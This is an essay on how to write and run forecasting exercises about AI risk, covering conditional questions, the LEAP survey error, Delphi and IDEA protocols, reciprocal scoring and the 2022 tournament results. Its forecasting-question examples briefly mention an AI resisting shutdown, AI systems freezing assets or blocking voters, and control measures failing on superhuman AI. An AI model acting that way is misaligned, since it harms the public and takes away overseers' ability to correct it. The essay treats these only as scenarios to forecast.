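The "if" in a conditional question is ambiguous. Suppose the crux is whether the United States will adopt a set of AI regulations by 2030. A participant could imagine the world as they expect it to be, add the regulations, and estimate how much safer it becomes. Or they could imagine learning in 2030 that the regulations had passed, and ask what else must have happened, perhaps that AI had frightened Congress into acting. Statisticians write the probability of an outcome $A$ given the regulations $B$ as $P(A \mid \text{do}(B))$ in the first case and $P(A \mid B)$ in the second.

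The two can point in opposite directions. Imagine a 30% chance that AI becomes alarming by 2030. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if it does and 2% if it doesn't, and regulation would cut either risk by a quarter. Congress regulates with a probability of 80% in the alarming world and 10% in the calm one. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{regulation}) = \frac{0.24 \times 0.15 + 0.07 \times 0.015}{0.24 + 0.07} \approx 12\%,$$

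while the same calculation without regulation gives about 3.6%. A forecaster with these beliefs should be more worried after hearing that the regulations have passed, even though they make every possible world safer.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from participants' written reasoning that most were treating the event as evidence about the world. One concerned participant, for example, said their forecast would fall to about 25% if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. This was because growth that fast would mean very powerful AI existed and humanity had survived at least a year of it, not because they thought growth prevents catastrophes.

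This limits what policymakers can learn from the answers. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 18% if the US government adopted at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by the end of 2030, and about 28% if it did not. Some of that difference may reflect what adopting the policies would reveal about the government, so it is not necessarily the group's estimate of how much the policies would reduce the risk.

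Participants may also picture different events when they read the same question. If organizers ask whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried participant may imagine it defying powerful governments, while a skeptic imagines a minor incident that technically meets the criteria. They would then report different updates, even if they would react identically to the same incident.

Conditional forecasts can be unstable too. In one exercise, the concerned group forecast the chance of existential catastrophe if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. Their median was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, which was below the 25% they had started the project with. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% or lower to 90% or higher. The organizers had added some clarifications to the longer version, so extra time may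 not be the only reason for the change.

### Letting later opinion decide

Some disputes can't be settled by any statistic. For example, no agency publishes a date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). One solution is to write a question about what a specified group of people will say later.

LEAP, the repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, uses this method. In spring 2026, its organizers asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times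 as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The question now has an answer that someone can look up, but a forecast depends on both when AI will meet the definition and how long the panel will take to say so. Someone who expects AI to meet the definition in 2045 and the panel to take five years to recognize it should answer 2050, as should someone who expects AI to meet it in 2050 and the panel to notice at once.

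Even careful organizers can summarize a question imprecisely. A footnote on the same page describes the AGI question as asking when a commercial system first beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard of skill than the question sets, and the footnote omits the question's cost limit and panel. The headline result, a median date of 2050, is also easy to misread. The experts gave that date on the assumption that the panel would agree before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A person holding both median views would therefore give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance (half of 80%), not 50%.

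### The error in LEAP's first report

LEAP's organizers made a more serious mistake of this kind in 2025. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid". The original version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

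But a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and the pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how much it could matter. In titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely but doesn't fully trust the panel to recognize it. That expert should answer differently depending on the question:

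| What the organizers ask | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", scored by squared error? | 35% |
| The same, scored by absolute error? | 20% |

The 36% comes from assuming that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress has been rapid and a 20% chance if it hasn't, since $0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 0.36$. For the last two rows, the expert expects about 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid and 20% if it hasn't. The expert's best forecast is the probability-weighted average of these two percentages under squared error and their median under absolute error, which here is the more likely of the two.

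The calculation also works in reverse. If an expert with the same opinion of the panel answered 23% to LEAP's question under squared-error scoring, that expert would believe rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. The published figure could therefore have been several times higher than the probability such experts believed.

After discussions with titotal, the organizers corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. They defended the design, arguing that a forecast of the panel's verdict can be scored in 2030, unlike a personal opinion about whether progress was "rapid". They also pointed out that the report's main findings did not depend on this question. titotal accepted both points.

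Correcting the description did not fix the data, because nobody knows which question the panelists thought they were answering. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and the organizers included no reminder at the end of what they had asked. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. The people who wrote the survey had themselves confused a vote share with a probability, so some respondents probably did too.

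### Percentages and odds

People may also give very different estimates depending on the answer format. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the risk of human extinction by 2100. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5%, close to the tournament experts' 6%. In a follow-up, the institute showed examples of low-probability events to people from the same sample and asked them for odds, such as 1 in 1,000. Their estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude, which would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

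One explanation is that people asked for a percentage think of numbers between 1 and 99, so even 1% feels low. Odds remind them of lotteries and lightning strikes, for which 1 in a million is an ordinary answer. But the examples alone could have had the same effect, and the survey can't separate their effects because the institute changed both at once.

The institute did not run the same test on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking personally, thought the effect would be smaller for both, because most of the experts already had views about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but a smaller effect could still matter. The concerned and skeptical medians in 2023 differed by a little over two orders of magnitude, so even a small fraction of the public's shift, on a logarithmic scale, would matter if it affected one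 group more than the other.

### Building questions from interviews

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tried to find better questions, whereas the organizers in the earlier examples already had a question and needed to word it well. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

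The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewee then looked for an event that was at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially, often one that could happen by 2030. Assuming that event had happened, they looked for a later one that would change the probability again, and then usually a third. The result was a *conditional tree*, a chain of possible warning signs with a revised risk estimate at each step. To encourage good suggestions, the researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

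Interviewees could suggest ideas without exact wording, and a separate team turned these into 75 questions, usually by drafting several versions and comparing them. For each version, the team considered how a trivial event might produce a "yes", how an important one might be missed, and how hard the wording would be for forecasters to understand. One question is about AI systems taking away people's ordinary freedoms by 2030. It resolves yes if, among other possibilities, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

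Eight superforecasters made one-minute forecasts on all 75 questions, which the researchers used to help choose a shortlist. The researchers then asked the superforecasters and 11 concerned experts for more careful forecasts. They ranked the questions by value of information, meaning how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. According to the superforecasters, the project's 2030 questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Questions about AI-made movies and language models playing chess scored almost zero.

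This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The comparison set a low bar, because people who write questions for forecasting platforms mostly aren't trying to predict extinction. There were also so few respondents that one person could change a ranking. The question about lost freedoms came first among those resolving in 2030, largely because of one superforecaster. That person thought such a loss was only 0.5% likely, but would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

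The superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harms, while the experts focused more on AI capabilities and *alignment*, whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The experts' top question was whether the world would still have no aligned AGI in 2070. On average, a yes answer would have raised the experts' estimate of extinction risk by half but lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took a yes to mean that nobody had built AGI at all.

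Seven of the superforecasters also judged all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%. It rose to 6.2% if AI killed more than a million people without prompting an effective global response and experts judged that extinction-level pathogens would soon be practical and fairly cheap to make. The estimate rose about elevenfold if all four warning signs appeared and fell by about 70% if none did. The public can forecast four of the project's questions, along with extinction, on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) page.

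The method takes a lot of work, and the experts were more willing to suggest questions than to judge them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend developing only one or two questions from each interview in future.

### Design rules

These cases support several rules for anyone writing questions for a divided panel:

1. List the near misses. Identify serious outcomes that fall just outside the definition, and ask about the likeliest ones separately.
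2. Look for cheap ways to get a yes. Rosenberg and colleagues summarize their question on escalating disasters as being about two events with growing numbers of deaths. Under the full wording, $1 billion of damage followed by $10 billion of damage would be enough, even if nobody died.
3. Say what "if" means. When the condition is a policy, ask separately what the policy would do and what its adoption would reveal.
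4. Split questions that combine opposite outcomes. "No AGI" and "only unaligned AGI" should never share a yes.
5. Let both sides choose the judges. In 2023, a panel with equal numbers of nominees from each camp was to settle ambiguities about AI regulation. But the concerned team alone was to choose the experts who would decide whether anyone had solved the alignment problem, which gives a skeptic little reason to accept the verdict.
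6. Ask about the world before asking about the verdict. titotal suggests asking how likely rapid progress is, then how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", and then what share would choose it if progress really had been rapid. The first answer gives the expert's belief, and the organizers can score forecasts of the panel's behavior later.
7. Test the number format on the panel itself. Randomly giving half the participants percentages and half odds would show how much the format matters for experts, at almost no cost.
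8. Try questions out on the people who will use them. For Conditional Trees, colleagues who knew the concerned experts well ranked questions on their behalf. The experts' second choice among the 2030 questions turned out to be one that the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half of the rankings.

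## Organizing the exchange: rebuttals, incentives and recorded updates

Once both sides accept the questions, the organizers have to decide who sees whose forecasts, and when. When a group argues in a meeting, people tend to defer to whoever is senior or loud, and doubters keep quiet. Researchers who study expert judgment have developed several procedures that limit these pressures while still letting participants exchange reasons.

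### The Delphi method

Participants in a Delphi exercise never meet, and each privately answers a questionnaire, giving numbers and usually comments. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers without names, and they all answer again, sometimes for several rounds. The group's forecast is the average or median of the final answers. The method originally aimed for consensus, but many current versions do not.

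In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate forecasts in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured methods.

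These counts don't show how large the advantage is. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
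| Delphi: two written rounds | 5.62 |
| Nominal group: write, talk, write again | 5.92 |
| Prediction market: trade on the answer | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meeting | 7.21 |

Delphi's average error was 22% smaller than that of the meetings, but with only 11 groups per method, the differences among the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only structured method that significantly improved on the average of its members' initial estimates.

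The students were all guessing at almanac facts, so they had little to teach each other. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to help more when participants know different things or differ in rank. A panel of AI specialists and superforecasters fits that description fairly well, but the experiment did not test such a group.

### The IDEA protocol

Delphi's restrictions on contact make misunderstandings hard to clear up. The IDEA protocol, named for its four steps, adds a real discussion between two private estimates:

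1. *Investigate.* Each person studies the question alone and gives a low estimate, a high estimate and a best estimate. For quantities, they also state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range.
2. *Discuss.* Everyone sees the group's answers without names. A facilitator asks people to explain their reasoning, challenge the evidence and agree on what the question means.
3. *Estimate.* Each person privately answers again, with no obligation to agree.
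4. *Aggregate.* The organizers combine the second answers mathematically.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, ran the procedure by email over five weeks. They asked 76 people about upcoming measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and could later score 13 questions. Participants had two weeks for their first answers, ten days for discussion and a few days to revise.

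Some of the largest improvements came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant estimated that divers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey, apparently confusing the count with the percentage of coral cover. During the discussion, the participant revised the estimate to 0.6, compared with a true figure of 0.14.

Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. However, averaging reduced error more than discussion did. On the study's error scale, the median participant scored 0.042 in the first round, while the median group average scored about 0.032 before discussion and 0.027 afterward. The groups' ranges, which were meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterward.

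The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues' *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* has the same limitation. They used IDEA with 150 volunteers in the US intelligence forecasting tournament, and most who revised their forecasts became more accurate. People who posted more comments and links were also more accurate, but diligent forecasters probably post more anyway. Hanea and colleagues add that the Good Judgment Project, whose forecasters could share information and criticize each other's reasoning online, also found that structured discussion improved performance.

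Discussion can also make forecasts converge without improving them. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* describes an IDEA exercise on how African plants and animals respond to different land uses. The organizers did not ask for consensus, but the uncertainty around the experts' average scores shrank for 85% of the vertebrate scores and 88% of the plant scores. The experts may have resolved misunderstandings or moved toward a shared mistake. Hanea and colleagues note that convergence in Delphi exercises does not necessarily bring accuracy.

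### What each component guards against

**Private first forecasts** keep estimates independent by protecting against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. In the IDEA protocol, participants give a range before their best estimate so that they don't just add a margin to their favorite number. But people can also anchor on their own answers, and writing a forecast down may make them more attached to it. Hemming and colleagues' participants typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates, and the researchers thought they were reluctant to revise.

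**Anonymity** protects against deference. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers planning trials in rare diseases, recommends removing names from the plots of first-round answers so that seniority and reputation don't affect how people judge the answers. Participants may still recognize each other during the discussion, especially in a field as small as AI safety. Anonymity therefore matters most for the second forecast, because someone who has defended a probability of 10% in front of colleagues can then privately submit 4%.

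**Written rationales** give people something to evaluate besides a number. Without them, a skeptic who learns that an engineer estimates a 20% probability can only defer to that estimate or ignore it. Hanea and colleagues cite research suggesting that forecasts improve between rounds only if the feedback includes reasons. Graefe and Armstrong's prediction markets fit this pattern, since traders saw prices but no explanations and did about as badly as the meetings. But the traders also found the software difficult, so the missing explanations may not be the cause.

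A moderator can prevent hostility and keep the discussion on the question. In the reef study, participants sent their comments to the moderator, who circulated them once a day and asked the people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain them. It is harder to quarrel when every message goes through someone else. But this gives the moderator a lot of power over what participants see, so both sides need to trust that person, as Latham and Erez trusted Locke in 1988.

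**Opponent summaries** guard against caricature. Before replying to an argument, each participant must summarize it in a way its author accepts. Suppose a skeptic writes, "You think AI will turn evil." The opponent might correct this to "I think we may train it to pursue the wrong goal, and be unable to stop it." The skeptic revises the summary until the opponent approves it, and only then writes a rebuttal. A stubborn opponent could withhold approval forever, so the moderator should limit the number of drafts. Participants may understand each other's arguments and still keep their original forecasts.

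A final private forecast with a reason for each change shows whether the debate persuaded anyone. The starfish correction greatly changed the estimate without changing anyone's mind about starfish. Forecasts about AI can change for similar reasons. If a specialist goes from 8% to 5% after noticing that the question covers extinction but not an AI takeover, the log should record a drop of 0.5 in log-odds and label it "reread the question". Other useful labels are "new fact", "new argument", "arithmetic error" and "moved toward the group". People aren't always right about why they changed their minds, so these labels are fallible evidence. The log should also distinguish people who reviewed a forecast and kept it from those who never returned to it.

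### Paying people to predict each other

A forecast about 2100 can't win a prize for accuracy during the tournament, because the outcome isn't known yet. *Reciprocal scoring* compares it with another group's forecast instead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which organizers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median. The penalty is the squared distance in percentage points, so if the other group's median is 4%, a forecast of 5% loses one point and a forecast of 10% loses 36.

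The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win only if all three answers match. Any of the three numbers is a stable outcome, because once everyone gives the same answer, nobody can gain by changing theirs alone. But if everyone knows that Anna always does the serious modeling, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too, and 500 million becomes the only stable outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as the Schelling point, meaning the answer people naturally choose when they have to match each other without communicating.

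However, people can match each other without being right. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classifies reciprocal scoring as a group version of "output agreement", in which people earn money by giving the same answer as someone else. Suppose a famous survey puts some risk at 1%, while a forecaster's own research suggests 9%. She trusts both equally, so her honest estimate is 5%. She expects the other group's research to average about 5% too. But those forecasters have also seen the survey, and if they average the two figures as she did, their median will be about 3%. To match them, she should report 3%. If the others reason the same way, they will go lower too, and the only stable outcome is for everyone to repeat the survey's 1%. Forecasters who also care about being right will stop between 1% and their honest estimates.

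This problem doesn't arise in Karger and colleagues' mathematical model because its forecasters have only private, unbiased information. The researchers do address related worries. They argue that forecasters don't benefit from assuming the other group is biased if its members all have excellent records. They also consider a forecaster who finds an obscure article and ignores it because the other group may not have seen it. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. To discourage laziness and collusion, they suggest requiring visible contributions to the discussion and hiding who is on each team.

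These replies work better for obscure articles than for disputes about AI risk, where both groups may know the same arguments but weigh them differently. Someone convinced by an argument that most superforecasters reject will lose money by reporting what they believe. The reasoning about Anna also assumes that people who do the work expect one another to reach the same answer, but someone whose estimate is 0.1% can hardly expect that of someone whose estimate is 20%.

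In the paper's main experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten figures for the end of June 2021, including the price of oil and the temperature in New York. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three schemes, which awarded $100 prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median errors were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for matching and −0.34 for the lottery, so paying people to match the panel worked about as well as paying them to be right. Matching did slightly worse on a secondary measure that included the ranges participants gave (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). But all these questions resolved within a month and participants had links to past data, so the task was much easier than forecasting AI risk in 2100.

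The researchers then tried the method on a question that nobody could resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many US COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). Such agreement does not guarantee accuracy. The teams also forecast total deaths, and their combined medians of 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021 were too low. The United States reported nearly 379,000 deaths in 2020 and another 317,000 by late September 2021.

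In an anonymous survey afterward, seven of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. The average difference was modest, at about 15%.

Organizers can reduce this problem by asking participants both what they believe and what they expect the other group to say. Only the second question needs a prize for matching the other group's answer. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call this pairing "shadowing". Its main advantage is that forecasters can learn within days how well they predicted the other group, even if the event is decades away.

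The 2022 tournament asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of other people's. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the superforecasters who were best at predicting others' answers put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People who understand their opponents may worry less, but the pattern could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. That assumption leads to accurate predictions for someone near the median and poor ones for someone at 32%, whoever is right about the risk.

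### Threads or calls, mixed or opposed teams

Graefe and Armstrong's meetings were in person, so they are only indirect evidence about video calls. The students enjoyed talking and rated the groups that met as more cooperative than the Delphi groups. Yet they were most confident in Delphi's answers and least confident in those from the face-to-face meetings. Among the earlier experiments that Graefe and Armstrong cite, one found write-talk-write groups more accurate than Delphi and two found no difference.

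Written threads leave a record, give people time to check sources, and work across time zones. In the reef study, only 31 people reported attending the opening teleconference, although 101 had signed up. Calls are better for resolving misunderstandings, since participants can ask a question and get an answer within seconds. A sensible compromise is to hold a call in the middle of a project and have participants write their forecasts privately before and after it.

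Organizers also have to choose between mixed teams and opposing teams whose members already agree. In a mixed team, a specialist can correct a superforecaster's technical mistake early, and a superforecaster can point out that the specialist has ignored how often similar predictions failed. Opposing teams may build stronger cases, but their members may feel obliged to defend their side. None of these experiments compared the two arrangements, and Karger and colleagues described the right blend of generalists and specialists as an open question in their 2022 report.

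The makeup of the teams also affects what reciprocal scoring measures. When two teams have similar mixes of people, predicting the other team's median is supposed to substitute for predicting the truth, but when the other team consists of committed skeptics, it mainly tests whether someone understands skeptics. This is still useful because it can reveal misunderstandings about the size of the disagreement. For example, a worried expert might expect the skeptics to say 5% when they say 0.1%.

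Neither arrangement needs large teams. In the reef study, the average of all 58 people's final answers was no more accurate than the typical group of five to nine.

### Publishing a list of agreements

Opponents can also skip the scoring and write down what they agree on. In November 2025, people from both sides of a well-known dispute published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own research and rapidly transforms the world. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's effects would spread gradually, like those of electricity.

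The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of its co-authors looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft based on conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. This resembles an opponent summary, except that both sides approve a single text.

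They listed 11 points of agreement, including that AI alignment remained unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous. They also agreed that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can at least as well, probably would not arrive before 2029. The "AI 2027" authors agreed "only barely", and their median dates ranged from 2030 to 2035.

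The most useful point of agreement was that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, but that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan said that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful. They thus named in advance something that would count against them, which is close to what an adversarial collaboration requires. The agreement also narrows the dispute to whether strong AGI can arrive that soon.

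Someone who reads only a rebuttal could miss how much the two sides agree on. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. In the joint essay, both sides say that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that controls can help with weaker systems, but the "AI 2027" authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

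A joint list takes little effort to produce, but its wording can hide disagreement. The essay says that none of its authors would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. One author might have meant a 20% chance and another 70%. Future lists could show such differences by including each author's probability for every prediction.

### A specimen schedule

The following plan is for ten AI specialists and ten superforecasters. About a quarter of the reef study's participants withdrew between rounds, so the organizers should recruit around 26 people to finish with 20. The participants form two groups, each with equal numbers of specialists and superforecasters, and the groups have no contact until they have submitted their final forecasts.

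| Week | What participants do | What the organizers record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restate each question in their own words and report ambiguities | Misreadings and changes to the wording |
| 2 | Privately give a range, a best estimate and a written rationale, and predict the other group's median | Time-stamped forecasts and rationales |
| 3 | Forecast again without feedback, then read their own group's anonymous answers and start a moderated thread | Changes made before anyone saw feedback; all comments and links |
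| 4 | Summarize the case of someone in their group with a very different forecast | Every draft, the corrections and whether the opponent approved |
| 5 | Write rebuttals to the approved summaries | Concessions and factual claims that someone can check |
| 6 | Join one moderated call per group | Attendance, a transcript and misunderstandings resolved |
| 7 | Privately submit final forecasts and predict the other group's final median | Each change in log-odds and its stated reason, or "reviewed, no change" |
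| 8 | Draft a joint list of agreements and disagreements, then complete an anonymous survey | Each person's probability for every item, prizes for predicting the other group, and admitted misreporting |

The extra forecast in week 3 gives a rough estimate of how much people change their minds just by thinking again, which neither IDEA study could measure.

None of the studies of Delphi, IDEA and reciprocal scoring above tested the week 4 summaries. These studies also provide little support for the moderator and the update log, because the researchers who used a facilitator or asked for revisions did not compare those groups with groups that went without. Organizers could test the summaries by randomly assigning half the pairs to write them and the other half to go straight to rebuttals. A single panel of ten pairs could detect only a very large effect, so several panels would need to run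 the same test and pool their results.

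## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute combined several of these procedures in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Participants made private forecasts, wrote their reasons, debated in teams and earned money partly for predicting one another's answers. They produced more than five million words. The organizers had expected argument to lead forecasters to update on each other, as they recalled in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, but few did.

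Tetlock and Karger had applied for funding in summer 2021. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger explains that the philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and that people often cited its risk estimates although they were one person's opinion on several subjects. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at 10%. Some people also claimed to have predicted COVID-19. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group believed about such risks, so they set out to run one. Their team spent about six months on definitions.

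### Who took part

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate change, while the other 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. (In its post on the AI results, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the two totals the wrong way round, but it also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, which is impossible if there were only 80.)

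To find experts, the organizers contacted university departments, research labs and organizations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Phil Tetlock's research team told potential recruits in its *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* that they would compete on the accuracy of their forecasts and the persuasiveness of their reasons. Hundreds of people applied, and the organizers offered places to those with the most expertise.

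These experts were not typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as one of the world's most important problems. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it, so some of the difference between the groups probably existed before any of them learned about AI.

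A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested another selection effect. Superforecasters enter long tournaments as a hobby, but it is odd for a working scientist to spend a summer on one. The experts who agreed to take part may therefore have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. This is only a guess, though a personality questionnaire could test it.

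About 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, leaving 39 experts and 72 superforecasters at the end. The experts' share of participants fell from almost half to about a third.

### Four stages

| Stage | What participants did | Whose forecasts and reasons they could read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecast alone | Nobody else's |
| 2 | Joined a team of people like themselves and revised their forecasts | Those of their own team |
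| 3 | Continued in a merged team of experts and superforecasters, and revised again | Those of the merged team |
| 4 | Read what other teams had written and revised a final time | Those of other teams as well |

Experts and superforecasters first met in stage 3, after everyone had made a forecast and discussed it within their own group. The expert teams in stage 2 mixed specialists from all the subjects, so an AI researcher might have debated AI with a climate scientist.

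Every participant had to answer the main questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions on topics such as AI progress and the future of democracy. Each team also wrote up the main arguments for and against its members' forecasts, and other teams read these write-ups in stage 4.

The organizers paid for accuracy using a standard scoring rule on questions that would resolve by 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. One superforecaster worried that this would encourage groupthink, although asking people separately for their own forecasts should have reduced the risk.

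The tournament also offered prizes for good written rationales, and bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted others' forecasts well. The stated aim was to reward arguments that made other people more accurate. For questions about 2100, however, nobody can yet tell whether an argument improved a forecast or merely changed it. The same superforecaster admitted paying little attention to these rewards.

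### The gap between experts and superforecasters

These were the median forecasts for 2100, with the experts being specialists in the risk concerned. (Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors.)

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
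| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 0.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The institute describes specialists and superforecasters as furthest apart on AI and most similar on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, where their extinction forecasts differ by 2.6 for AI and 0.5 for nuclear war. In log-odds, the gaps are almost identical, at 2.1 and 2.0, because both groups gave extinction from nuclear war a lower probability. The comparison is rough because there were at most 12 nuclear specialists.

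Experts were several times more worried than superforecasters about both technologies, so the dispute is not peculiar to AI. But the two groups' medians were nearly the same for asteroids, solar flares and other causes outside human control. Karger takes this as evidence that experts don't inflate every small probability. There is a long record of natural disasters from which to calculate a base rate, but no record of extinctions caused by machines.

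Effective altruism can't explain the whole pattern either. If the experts had simply adopted that movement's best-known estimates, they would have been less worried about nuclear war. Ord put the risk of a nuclear existential catastrophe at 0.1%, less than a fifth of the nuclear experts' median for extinction alone. The experts were less worried about AI than Ord was.

Biological risks are harder to compare because the organizers asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in a one-off survey after the tournament. The project's funders had feared that discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous ideas. The superforecasters put the chance of a biological catastrophe at 1.8%, about the same as for AI, but they put biological extinction at 0.012%, roughly a thirtieth of their figure for AI. Nobody debated these questions in the main tournament, so the answers provide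 no evidence about whether participants could persuade each other.

The gap between the two groups' AI forecasts also depends on the date. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' median was 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. The experts' median was therefore 200 times as high, compared with about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from about 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

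### What they agreed about

Both groups expected advanced AI this century. The experts' median date for a system with a long list of capabilities was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger suspects that the superforecasters imagined society absorbing new capabilities gradually and under regulation.

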